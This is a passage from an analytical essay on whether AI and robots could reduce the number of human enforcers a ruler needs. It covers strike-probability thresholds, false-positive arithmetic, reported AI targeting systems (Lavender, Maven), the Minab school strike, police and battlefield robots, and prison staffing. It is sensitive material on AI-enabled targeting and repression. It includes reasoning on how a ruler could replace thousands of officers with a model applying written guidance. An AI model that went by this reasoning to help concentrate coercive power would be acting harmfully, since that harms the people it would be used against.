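War mostly belongs in the right-hand column, because enemies hide and plant false data. It also tends towards the bottom row, because allies, generals and politicians want different things. An enemy who learns what the software is good at will try to change the problem. Even junior soldiers would therefore need to understand local politics and know when to distrust the software. A later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), again concludes that relying on AI will make people in war "even more important, not less".

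But a task can become more important while fewer people do it. A ruler who wants to depend on fewer enforcers cares how many people are needed to exercise judgement, and the 2020 essay also explains how that number could fall.

### Setting the threshold once

Goldfarb and Lindsay write that if a commander can state in advance exactly when to act, a machine can apply that one human judgement to a great many cases. They add that this gives organisations a reason to concentrate decisions at the top.

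Such a rule could set a probability threshold for attacking. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a fighter, *b* the gain from attacking a fighter, and *c* the loss from attacking someone who isn't one. On average, an attack is worth it to the ruler when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means when *p* is greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*). A ruler who thinks a wrongful killing loses nine times as much as a correct one gains should require a probability above 90 per cent. If the loss and gain are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If the loss is a twentieth of the gain, the threshold is just under 5 per cent. Software can estimate *p* for every person in the country, and the ruler has to choose *b* and *c* only once.

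Armies used numerical thresholds to choose targets long before they had computers. On India's frontier, an RAF rule normally required a group of at least ten people before a pilot could bomb, but one flight commander bombed nine. He could bend the rule because he was the one flying. A more merciful pilot could have decided that a group of ten was a wedding party and spared them. Software that applied the rule exactly would remove both kinds of discretion.

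Goldfarb and Lindsay think many cases are too unusual for a fixed rule, and they give medicine as an example. Some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, but two patients with diabetes or depression may need quite different ones, so a doctor has to judge each case. The same is true of the union. The police can't decide whom to arrest by a single number, because they may learn more by leaving the secretary free until he leads them to the treasurer, and arresting a popular priest could start the strike they want to prevent.

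This objection was stronger in 2020 than it is now, because machines then needed precise rules. A language model can follow written guidance about priests, informers and public anger, and apply it to cases the writer never imagined. The ruler cannot be sure that the model will apply the guidance as he would, but a small staff could check a sample of its decisions each week and rewrite the guidance where they disagreed. Human judgement would still determine who gets arrested, but it might be the judgement of a dozen people in the capital instead of thousands of officers around the country.

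### A list that is mostly wrong

A threshold works only if the probabilities are right, and a list of suspected fighters has the same weakness as police alerts, because what the system is meant to detect is rare in both cases. In an illustrative population of 1,000,000 people, 1,000 are fighters, and a system catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Fighters | Others | Total |
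|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Population | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 people flagged, or about 8 per cent, are fighters. Yet the company that sells the system could truthfully advertise it as 99 per cent accurate, because it classifies 989,910 of the million people correctly. A system that never flagged anybody would be 99.9 per cent accurate by that measure.

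The list is still useful for deciding whom to investigate, because a person on it has about a one in 12 chance of being a fighter, compared with one in 1,000 for a person picked at random. But anyone who treats it as a list of fighters will be wrong about roughly 11 of every 12 people on it.

A human reviewer can correct an AI system's judgement of who is a target only with information the system did not use. If the system flagged a man because he often telephones fighters, rereading his phone records will make him look just as guilty. The reviewer needs local knowledge, such as the fact that he is the only plumber in the district, perhaps learned by asking a neighbour or watching his van for a week.

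The reviewers also have to be very accurate. If they kept 95 per cent of the fighters and removed 90 per cent of the others, 855 fighters and 999 other people would remain, so more than half of the people left on the list would not be fighters. To get a list that is nine-tenths fighters, they would have to remove about 99 per cent of the 9,990 others, leaving only 95.

Reviewing everyone on the list at four hours a case takes 43,560 hours, or a year's work for about 25 people. One person could finish in 61 hours by spending 20 seconds on each case, but would have no time to learn anything new about the people on the list.

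A ruler who cared little about mistakes, with a threshold of 5 per cent, could save a great deal of labour by skipping the review, because the average person on the list is already above that threshold. The violence would then be close to indiscriminate, since eleven of every twelve victims would have done nothing. A ruler who thought this through would count the anger of the victims' families as part of *c*, and might set a much higher threshold even without any concern for the victims.

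### Lavender

The best-known system of this kind is Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

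According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 10 per cent of them wrong. It then allowed officers to treat the list as reliable without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to make sure the target was a man.

If the sample was typical, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had little or no connection to an armed group. The army could also have made more mistakes than it realised, because it judged the sample by its own definition of a militant, which the officers told Abraham kept shifting. When their superiors defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

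A 20-second check could catch a woman on the list, but not a man who shared a fighter's name or had bought a fighter's old phone. A few people made the judgements that mattered when they set the threshold for marking someone as a target and the number of bystanders the army would accept killing along with each one. The officers say that number was 15 or 20 for a junior militant in the early weeks. If their account is right, Lavender is a real case of senior officers choosing the terms once and applying them to tens of thousands of people.

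The army denies much of this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said its analysts must examine each target independently. Nobody outside the army has been able to check the list or the sample.

Another Israeli system, Habsora, proposes targets such as buildings. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, explains why the army wanted it. According to +972 Magazine, the air force used to run out of worthwhile targets when it struck 100 to 200 a day. In the first weeks of the war in Gaza, it struck an average of about 478 a day. Sources told the magazine that an operator reviewed Habsora's choices only very quickly.

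### The Maven Smart System

The American armed forces use the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's 2017 effort to reduce its video analysts' workload. The software company Palantir supplies most of the system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how an officer uses it. Maven combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and a person is supposed to confirm it. The officer clicks on the target, and Maven ranks the aircraft and missiles that could hit it by distance, fuel and time. The officer chooses one, orders the strike on the same screen and watches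 the result.

The language model used so far, Anthropic's Claude, answers questions and looks for patterns in thousands of detections. An anonymous official said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

Much of the time Maven saves was previously spent finding and copying data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said analysts before Maven spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. The Pentagon's head of AI, Cameron Stanley, said the work had required eight or nine separate systems.

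In a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. The corps used about 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000. But this compares an exercise with a war. In an exercise, no enemy moves his missiles overnight and nobody dies if a target is wrong. Even if the true reduction in staff is a tenth as large, it is much bigger than any that drones achieved.

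The saving also applies to only part of the work. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that thousands of people gather intelligence and study satellite photos to build target lists before a war. Central Command had been compiling its list for decades. A cell of 20 can plan strikes quickly partly because many other people have already chosen the targets.

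The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and in the first 24 hours American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports senior officials as saying that Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons. CSIS calls the number of targets struck that day ten times what was possible before Maven existed. The American-led air campaign against Iraq in 1991 opened with strikes on 150 targets, according to Airwars. But after four days the Americans had announced only slightly more than 2,000 targets in Iran, so the pace fell sharply after the first day, when they could work through a list they had prepared long before.

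A small staff does not have time to check so many targets carefully. If 20 people worked twelve hours each and divided 1,000 targets among them, they would have about 14 minutes per target, less any time they spent on other work.

### The school at Minab

American forces also hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school that morning in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The boys had their classrooms on the ground floor and the girls on the floor above.

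When news of the war came, the school decided to close, and staff began phoning parents. One mother got her call at 11.08. Nasim Neyestani, a second-grade teacher, had already started calling the families of her 22 pupils on her own initiative. Parents collected 14 of them. The first missile hit at about 11.20, though one teacher put it a few minutes earlier. The principal moved a group of children to the prayer room for safety, and the second missile struck there. Neyestani died with the eight pupils who were still waiting.

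These details come from Iranian press interviews and other accounts that Airwars (2026) collected. Airwars identified by name at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children, none older than 13. Many of the adults were teachers, and at least seven were parents, some there to fetch their children. Earlier Iranian reports put the death toll at 168, and a local prosecutor later lowered it to 156.

President Trump suggested that Iran itself had hit the school. But munitions experts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that no other country in the war is known to have. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Admiral Bradley Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the deaths correlated with an American strike, but he did not accept responsibility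 and called the site an active base of the Revolutionary Guards, part of Iran's armed forces. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its investigation. Outsiders therefore know about the causes only from public evidence and from officials who described the inquiry to reporters.

### How the school came to be on the list

The evidence is strongest about the outdated data. The school building was once part of the Revolutionary Guards naval base next door. Satellite images show that a wall went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016, and that the school's brightly painted walls were visible by 2018. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found years of photographs of the pupils online, and the school also appeared in a local business directory.

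An American intelligence analyst recorded the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. But the analyst's digital tool had no link to the official target database, a 1980s system that depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its replacement is years late. Nobody corrected the entry after several later reviews of the building, and officers at Central Command used the old data to set the coordinates for the strike. In a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent, an official said that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

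Less is certain about the last human checks before the strike. American doctrine includes an optional procedure called target vetting, in which analysts test whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but reporters could not establish whether anyone vetted the school. Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the school, and linked their absence to staff cuts.

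Accounts of AI's role changed during the year. In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list, and former officers and others told Albergotti that people were to blame. They said the base was a fixed target, which analysts would have selected long in advance, whereas the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

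*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, published in September, that drew on accounts from people involved in the internal review. These people said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) adds that officials familiar with the inquiry listed the hurried timetable among the causes.

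The March and September accounts are compatible. People put the mistake into the database and failed to correct it. Maven then used the neglected entry to make a new recommendation, which some officers may have taken to mean that someone had recently checked the target. In neither account did Maven order the attack. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Albergotti describes Claude's job as scanning and summarising documents, and no published finding shows that it picked the school.

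Commentators have gone further than this evidence. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that the likely cause was unsuitable data in an AI target-selection system. Bloomberg's sources later partly supported this. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that, in his own assessment, a person had made the final decision. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a simple internet search would have turned up the school. That is plausible, but Maven was running that day with well over a hundred data sources and did not prevent the strike.

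Investigators outside the American government have focused on whether the strike broke the law. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Amnesty International reached a similar conclusion after finding that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 buildings in the base. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. None of these conclusions depends on whether software or a person proposed the target.

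The Minab case closely matches the box in Goldfarb and Lindsay's table where the aim is clear but the data are poor. It supports their claim that AI makes good data more valuable, but it is weaker evidence for the value of human judgement. As far as anyone has reported, no officer knew about the children and weighed their lives against the military gain. The officers had a fact wrong. The people responsible for checking it had several years to correct it, and a machine that reads business directories might have done so.

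Central Command seems to have drawn a similar lesson. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the command has tightened its procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. An automatic search for schools, clinics and recent building work would take little effort and could cover every target on a list. But it would also give AI part of the reviewer's job, and officers who trusted Maven's recommendations too much might also trust the AI's checks too much.

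### Rules on who selects targets

Under American doctrine, as The Decoder summarises it, a military commander decides whether to strike a target and must distinguish military from civilian objects. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets on their own once someone has switched them on. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on these weapons requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. A commander who approved a type of target, an area and a time limit in advance could meet the requirement.

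Companies can impose stricter conditions on the use of their own software, as Anthropic did when it refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude. But SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply their technology for classified networks, according to CSIS.

International rules are at an earlier stage. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

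Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover Lavender or Maven, because a person approves the strike in both cases, even if only after 20 seconds. The treaty would be even less likely to cover a police force that arrested everyone above a certain score, since the software would only produce a list of names and officers would make the arrests.

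## Can machines arrest people?

Once the police decide to arrest the bookkeeper, they have to find him, get into the house, make sure he is the right man and order him to come with them. If he refuses, they have to overpower him without killing him. They then search him, restrain him (usually with handcuffs) and take him to a cell. Machines have helped with most of these steps in real police work, nearly always with an officer controlling them. As of early December 2026, no police force seems to have reported a robot searching or handcuffing anyone.

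### Finding the suspect and getting in

Machines are best at finding people. On 28 May 2026 a California sheriff's department began sending drones to emergency calls in the city of Yucaipa. Bindman reports in *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home* that by late June the drones had gone to more than 100 calls and arrived before the deputies at 71 per cent of them. The department said the drones had helped with 12 arrests but gave few details of how.

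Getting into a building is harder. A small drone can fly through an open door, and a heavier police bomb-disposal robot can reach through a window, but a suspect can attack both. In August 2026, a man in Portland, Oregon, damaged a drone and a robot that officers had sent into a home to find him. According to Police1's *Ore. suspect arrested after attacking K-9 with pipe* (2026), the officers then sent in a dog, which subdued him even though he hit it with a pipe.

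Software can confirm a suspect's identity by comparing his face with a photograph. The gates at Zhangjiakou's ski resorts use such software, and a robot could use it indoors. The software would not help much if the suspect were lying face down, but an officer could turn him over or look in his wallet.

A robot can give orders through a loudspeaker, and a language model could answer a suspect's questions in his own language. But a suspect who has ignored human negotiators for two hours may well ignore a robot too.

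### Overcoming resistance

On 18 June 2026, deputies in Sacramento, California, surrounded a house where a man wanted for breaking his parole was hiding. When he did not respond to negotiators, a deputy flew a drone inside and found him in a corner of the garage, holding a knife. The deputies then attached a strong magnet to the drone, and the pilot used it to pull the knife out of his hand (CBS News, *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff*). The drone was a $999 model sold to hobbyists, according to DroneXL (2026). The sheriff's office called this a nationwide first, and Schneier (2026), in *Robot Police Officers*, called it "one small step towards robot police officers".

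This was a very small step, because the man did not resist. The deputies could not tell whether he was playing dead or lying in wait, and Bindman describes him as apparently unconscious. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reports that the drone team concluded he was in an altered state of consciousness. The deputies then used a robotic dog to clear debris and sent in a real dog to seize him.

He was not the first suspect to have a weapon taken by a police machine, either. In 2016, a man with a shotgun hid behind a barricade of dirt and fencing near Los Angeles. The sheriff's department sent a robot up behind him to take the gun, according to Gizmodo's *Police Robot Grabs Gun From Suspect in LA, Ending Standoff*.

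A robot in Lubbock, Texas, came closer to restraining someone in September 2024. Felix Delarosa had shut himself in a hotel room, and an officer had shot him after negotiations failed, according to The Nightly's *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during standoff in Texas*. When police sent a bomb-disposal robot to his window, he threw a sheet over it. The operator shook the sheet off and fired tear gas into the room. Counter-IED Report's *Texas* adds that Delarosa crawled out the broken window several minutes later and the operator drove the robot on top of him. SWAT officers then took him to an ambulance.

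The robot pinned a wounded man who was already on the ground. Police would have had more trouble using it on a healthy man who could run, and driving a heavy machine onto someone can injure or kill him.

Tear gas can force people out of hiding, but someone then has to seize them. *Watch Dallas Police Robot Flush Out Suspect in 6-Hour Culvert Standoff* describes a robot gassing a man hiding in a drainage tunnel. He ran out and fell, and about a minute later four officers took him into custody. Killing someone takes much less skill than seizing them. In July 2016, Dallas police used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead.

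### Searching, handcuffing and transport

An officer searching someone feels through layers of clothing for a blade or a phone while the person may be twisting away. To handcuff someone, the officer has to hold one moving wrist, bring the other behind the person's back and close a cuff around each. The grip has to be strong enough to hold an adult without breaking a wrist, and weight on a person's back can stop them breathing. Stun weapons don't remove the need to restrain someone physically. A Taser normally disables a person for about five seconds, and an officer has to use that time to get hold of them.

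In principle, a machine could do every part of this work. Robots could practise in computer simulations, on dummies and on volunteers in padded suits, and stronger hands with a better sense of touch would help. But learning to dance or sort parcels doesn't teach a robot to restrain a person, who may fight back.

Transport is easier if the passenger cooperates. In spring 2026, Ukrainian soldiers sent a robot to fetch a 77-year-old woman who was struggling to leave the ruined town of Lyman. Wilkins (2026), in *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot*, reports that the soldiers attached a piece of blanket with the words "grandma, sit down" to the robot, which carried her to safety. A driverless car could take the bookkeeper to a police station in much the same way, but someone would first have to put him in the car.

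### Police robots in China

The best-known police robots are on traffic duty in Hangzhou, China, where the technology firm SUPCON has deployed 15 since May 2026. CP24's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers*, a Reuters story, describes them as wheeled machines that are 1.88 metres tall and weigh 98 kilograms. They imitate the arm signals of traffic police, give directions and warn people who ride electric bikes without helmets. SUPCON says they work without remote control from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., moving between pre-set positions at a junction.

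SUPCON says the robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings and helped reduce helmetless riding by more than 40 per cent. Reuters could not verify these figures, and the city's traffic police did not respond to its questions. SUPCON also says the robots recognise violations with more than 95 per cent accuracy. If 5 per cent of the warnings were mistaken, that would be 8,500 mistakes. An error rate that hardly matters for polite reminders would matter a great deal if the robots arrested people.

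China's traffic police robots have no power to arrest anyone. The Next Web's *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* reports that they record a violation and send the file to a police centre, where a person decides what to do. The police have not said how many of these files led to a penalty. SUPCON expected to increase its fleet from nearly 50 robots in about eight cities to almost 200 by the end of 2026.

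In February 2025, a humanoid robot joined officers on patrol outside a shopping mall in Shenzhen. According to EyeShenzhen's *Robot joins police for routine patrol* (2025), it was 1.38 metres tall and weighed 40 kilograms, about the size of a ten-year-old. Another Shenzhen police robot, fitted with a surveillance camera, patrolled a tennis tournament that September. Robots like these may make the police more visible or show them more of a crowd, but officers still have to deal with anyone who causes trouble.

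Companies are promising more. OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* mentions riot-control robots at a Beijing trade fair in August 2026, but these were only exhibits. Singapore has a more specific plan to have humanoids help with dangerous police tasks and prison work by 2028, according to CNN Indonesia's *Singapura Bakal Punya Polisi Robot Humanoid AI 2028 Nanti* (October 2026).

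### Surrendering to robots in Ukraine

Robots have helped capture people in Russia's war against Ukraine. Most of Ukraine's ground robots are small vehicles that a soldier steers remotely. They carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, including deliveries, medical evacuations and attacks, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*.

In the summer of 2025 the Ukrainians were trying to capture a Russian trench in the Kharkiv region, where they had already lost soldiers. The New York Times' *Shorts on Troops Ukraine is Turning To Robots to Help Out* (2026) describes a video of the attack. Several robots drove towards the trench, each carrying 66 pounds of explosives, and a drone dropped a bomb to clear a path. One robot drove in and exploded while the others waited. Someone in the trench then held up a piece of cardboard that read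 "We want to surrender". Two Russian soldiers came out and walked to the Ukrainian lines.

Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces use ground robots to seize enemy position, capture Russian soldiers* reported that the brigade behind the attack announced in July that soldiers had surrendered to ground robots for the first time in history. In a later story carried by the Colorado broadcaster KRDO, CNN interviewed Mykola Zinkevych, the officer who commanded the attack, and said the claim to be first was hard to corroborate.

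On 13 April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had for the first time in the war taken an enemy position using only ground robots and drones, and that the Russians there had surrendered. He did not identify the operation. According to *No Boots, No Problem* (Gramegna, 2026), the government had not disclosed the place, the unit or a full timeline, and Russian confirmation was hard to find.

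Zelensky may not have been describing a new operation. The New York Times links his statement to the 2025 surrender. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests he meant a different attack, by another brigade north of Kharkiv. The Wall Street Journal had watched footage of that attack but reported no surrenders, and the brigade's spokesperson said soldiers who went in afterwards found Russian corpses. 404 Media dates the attack to December 2025, but a CSIS report cited in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* dates what is apparently the same attack to December 2024. Reporters have seen footage of robots attacking positions and of two men surrendering, but have not established when or where the victory Zelensky announced took place.

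Ukraine has reported other captures. Its defence minister said that more than 100 Russians had laid down their arms because of unmanned systems during the winter of 2025–26, according to the Lowy Institute. In one case near Huliaipole, Russians surrendered to a machine gun without realising it was mounted on a robot. Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian soldier who said that troops behind the robot aimed their weapons at the Russians and led them away.

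The largest claim came in the autumn of 2026, when Ukraine said it had captured more than 250 Russians in an offensive called Operation Vivaldi. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports that the Ukrainians had dropped robots with heavy guns more than 10 kilometres behind the Russian lines. CNN could not verify the surrender or the video of it, in which soldiers herd the prisoners together and make them count off.

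The robots were only one cause. Some prisoners said they had been eating bark and grass, and a Ukrainian officer told NV that the units had been encircled (*Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water*). Axe (2026), in *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power*, calls the offensive a classic combination of different forces "with a robotic twist". Robots did worse on their own that November, when Ukraine sent 28 armed robots towards Russian lines without soldiers and Russian drones defeated them, according to Axe (2026) in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*.

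RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) gives three reasons why robots are unlikely to replace infantry soon. First, most robots run on wheels or tracks and cannot climb, jump or wade as soldiers can. Second, an enemy can jam the radio link to the operator, and the alternative, a fibre-optic cable, limits the robot's range and can break. Third, driving without an operator is very hard on a battlefield. CSIS likewise found no fully autonomous weapons in use on the Ukrainian front, where people still decided whether to attack.

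Some of these problems are smaller for police. A robot can reach most front doors by road, and members of a banned trade union are less likely than the Russian army to jam its radio. But stairs and cluttered garages are still difficult for it, and police who want a suspect alive cannot blow up the building he is in.

### Why surrender is easier than arrest

The two Russians near Kharkiv came out of their trench because they expected to die if they stayed and hoped to live if they surrendered. Nobody had to find them in the trench, drag them out or carry them. The Ukrainians needed machines that could kill the two men, and operators who would hold their fire once the men gave up.

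The bookkeeper might instead sit down on his kitchen floor and refuse to move. He is unarmed, and the police want him alive so they can question him about the union's money. If he knows this, he has little reason to fear a robot with a machine gun. Two officers could easily carry him to the van, but a robot that can only threaten him could not.

A ruler who was willing to kill people for disobeying could arrest more people with the same machines. After a robot had shot a few people who refused to move, others might walk to the van when ordered to. Britain relied on a similar threat in Iraq when it bombed Sheikh Salim's house until he gave himself up. A robot therefore needs less dexterity if its owner will accept more deaths.

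Such threats would still fail in some cases. A suspect who expects torture or execution may prefer to be shot at home, and one who is deaf or unconscious, as the man in Sacramento may have been, cannot obey an order he does not hear. A dead suspect cannot name the union's other members, and killing an unarmed man in front of his neighbours may turn them against the government. The police could also use a milder threat, such as freezing the bookkeeper's bank account until he reported to the station. He might then go there by himself, and they would not need a robot.

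### Remote operators

A remote-controlled robot lets an enforcer work from somewhere else. When Ukrainian robots destroyed a school that Russian troops were using in Kupiansk, their drivers sat in a city far from the front, according to The New York Times. These operators are much safer than soldiers, but RAND points out that the robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. Soldiers still have to replace batteries, repair jammed guns and hold any ground the robots capture.

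Remote control might save police forces more staff than it saves armies, because arrests are short and come at irregular times. If 100 districts each keep one arrest team on call around the clock, and each team makes one one-hour arrest a day, the teams spend a total of 100 hours a day on arrests, so on average only about four are busy at once. If each district instead had robots that could make an arrest under remote control, teams in a single building could operate whichever robots were needed. Ten teams would nearly always be enough if the arrests came at random times.

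The number of teams on call would fall from 100 to ten even though people still controlled every movement. The real saving would be smaller, because officers on call do other work between arrests and each district would need someone to maintain its robots. No existing robot could make these arrests, but if one could, a government could reduce its arrest teams without making the robots fully autonomous. It could also choose operators with no ties to the districts and keep them far from any angry crowd, unlike the guards at the Berlin Wall.

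### What robots cost

Many robots already cost less than a year of a police officer's pay. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) puts the cost of a Ukrainian machine-gun robot at $10,000 to $30,000. One of these robots defended a road junction for 45 days, with drones watching from above and a remote operator firing the gun. But The New York Times reports that most ground robots at the front last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the Russians destroy them.

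The Chinese company Unitree launched a small humanoid, the G1, in 2024 for $16,000. It is about the size of a robot that patrolled in Shenzhen, and a machine strong enough to overpower an adult would probably cost more. Bank of America analysts estimated in 2025 that the parts for a humanoid cost about $35,000 and would cost $13,000 to $17,000 by the first half of the 2030s. Forecasts like this assume mass production, and they cover robots for factories and homes, where people rarely attack them.

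The price of a police robot may matter less than the number of operators it needs. Suppose a robot costs $30,000, lasts three years and needs $10,000 of repairs a year, for a total of $20,000 a year. Adding an operator at $80,000 a year brings the total to $100,000. Halving the robot's price would save only $5,000 a year. If one operator could supervise ten robots, the saving would be $72,000 a year per robot.

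### Who may make an arrest?

The Next Web says the Hangzhou robots have no arrest powers partly because Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment. Other legal systems also give the power of arrest to people. In England, for example, police constables may arrest suspects, and other people may do so in narrower circumstances, but a robot is neither a constable nor a person.

An officer can still use a machine. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that police had seized a driver, in the constitutional sense, when he fatally crashed into a truck they had placed across a road, even though no officer had touched him. The Lubbock operator could likewise use a robot to pin a suspect, although a court could ask whether the force was reasonable.

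A robot that chose whom to seize would raise harder questions, such as who had made the arrest and who was responsible if it seized the wrong person. A legislature could answer these questions by making the official who switched the robot on responsible for whatever it did, while a ruler who controls the courts could ignore them. But even with new legal powers, the Hangzhou robots could not restrain a struggling man.

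## Can machines run a prison?

An arrest may take an hour, but a three-year sentence means holding the bookkeeper for more than 26,000 hours. Guards watch him, count him, and unlock the doors between his cell and the yard. They search him and his mattress for phones, drugs and blades, bring his meals and tablets, and get him to a doctor when he is ill. If he fights with his cellmate, they pull the two apart. They also bargain with him. An officer who wants a quiet evening may let him keep an extra blanket, and in return the bookkeeper may persuade his cellmate to turn the radio down.

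### Posts and officers

An officer on a 40-hour contract works about 35 hours a week after leave, sickness and training, so a prison needs between four and five officers to cover one post around the clock. A prison that no longer needed ten such posts would employ 40 to 50 fewer officers.

The table shows what this might mean for a prison with about 1,000 prisoners. All the figures are illustrative, and each officer works 35 hours a week.

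| Work | Posts | Hours a week per post | Officers employed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Watching screens, corridors and walls | 10 | 168 | 48 |
| Staffing the housing units | 15 | 168 | 72 |
| Responding to fights and emergencies | 4 | 168 | 19 |
| Escorts, searches, meals and medicine | 20 | 60 | 34 |
| Total | 49 | | 173 |

Software that did all the watching would replace 48 of the 173 officers, or just over a quarter. Machines that also took over the escorts, searches, meals and medicine would replace another 34. Most of the remaining 91 are there in case something happens. A prison has to plan its response team around the worst fight it expects, so the team does not shrink when fights become rarer.

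Real prison systems employ many other people. According to the New Zealand Department of Corrections' *Long-Term Insights Briefing* (2026), the department had about 11,000 staff in January 2026, responsible for 11,133 people in prison and 25,636 in the community. That is nearly one employee per prisoner, but the total includes probation officers, nurses, psychologists and office staff.

### Earlier ways to save on guards

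In 1791 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham published his plan for the panopticon, a round prison with cells along the outer wall and an inspector's lodge in the middle. Blinds would hide the inspector, so prisoners would have to behave as if he were watching all the time. Bentham wanted the inspector to live there with a large family, who would watch the cells without pay because they would have little else to look at.

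Parliament eventually rejected Bentham's scheme, but other countries later built round prisons, and Stateville in Illinois had several round cell houses. One guard in the central tower there could see hundreds of cells, but if he saw a stabbing, other guards had to run up the stairs. AI could go further than Bentham's design by watching every cell at once through cameras, whereas he relied on prisoners never knowing whom the inspector was looking at.

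Until the early 1980s, Texas prisons got by with fewer guards by having tough inmates, known as building tenders, keep order in the cell blocks. Prison officials picked these inmates, who helped with counts, informed on other prisoners and beat those who defied them. In return they had better living conditions and more freedom to move around, and officers let many of them carry weapons. The sociologist James Marquart, who worked as a guard in one of these prisons while he studied it, described the system with Ben Crouch in *Judicial Reform and Prisoner Control* (1985).

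In 1980 a federal judge ruled in *Ruiz v. Estelle* that conditions in Texas prisons were unconstitutional, and in 1982 the state agreed to stop using building tenders. It then had to hire thousands of officers, going from roughly one for every 12 prisoners to about one for every six within a few years. The new officers were inexperienced, and gangs took over some of the building tenders' power. Prisoners killed 52 other prisoners in 1984 and 1985, before the violence subsided.

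The doubling of staff only roughly measures how much work the building tenders had done, because the court also ordered other improvements that needed officers. But it shows that a prison with few guards may still depend on many enforcers. The Nazi SS similarly relied on prisoner foremen, called kapos, to supervise other prisoners in its concentration camps.

### Why guards bargain

In the 1950s another sociologist, Gresham Sykes, studied the maximum-security prison in Trenton, New Jersey. In *The Society of Captives* (1958), he found that the guards depended on the prisoners' cooperation, even though they seemed to have almost total power. Prisoners felt no duty to obey. Guards could drag a man to a workshop, but force was a poor way to get useful work out of him. They had little left to threaten him with, since he had already lost most of what he valued. He had also received the usual privileges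 on arrival, so they had little to offer as a reward.

So the guards ignored minor offences, and in return the prisoners kept the block quiet, which superiors took as the sign of a good guard. Some guards grew friendly with men they saw every day. Others let prisoners do small parts of their job and then found it hard to take those tasks back. The guards also knew that prisoners might take them hostage in a riot, and that having been lenient would help them then.

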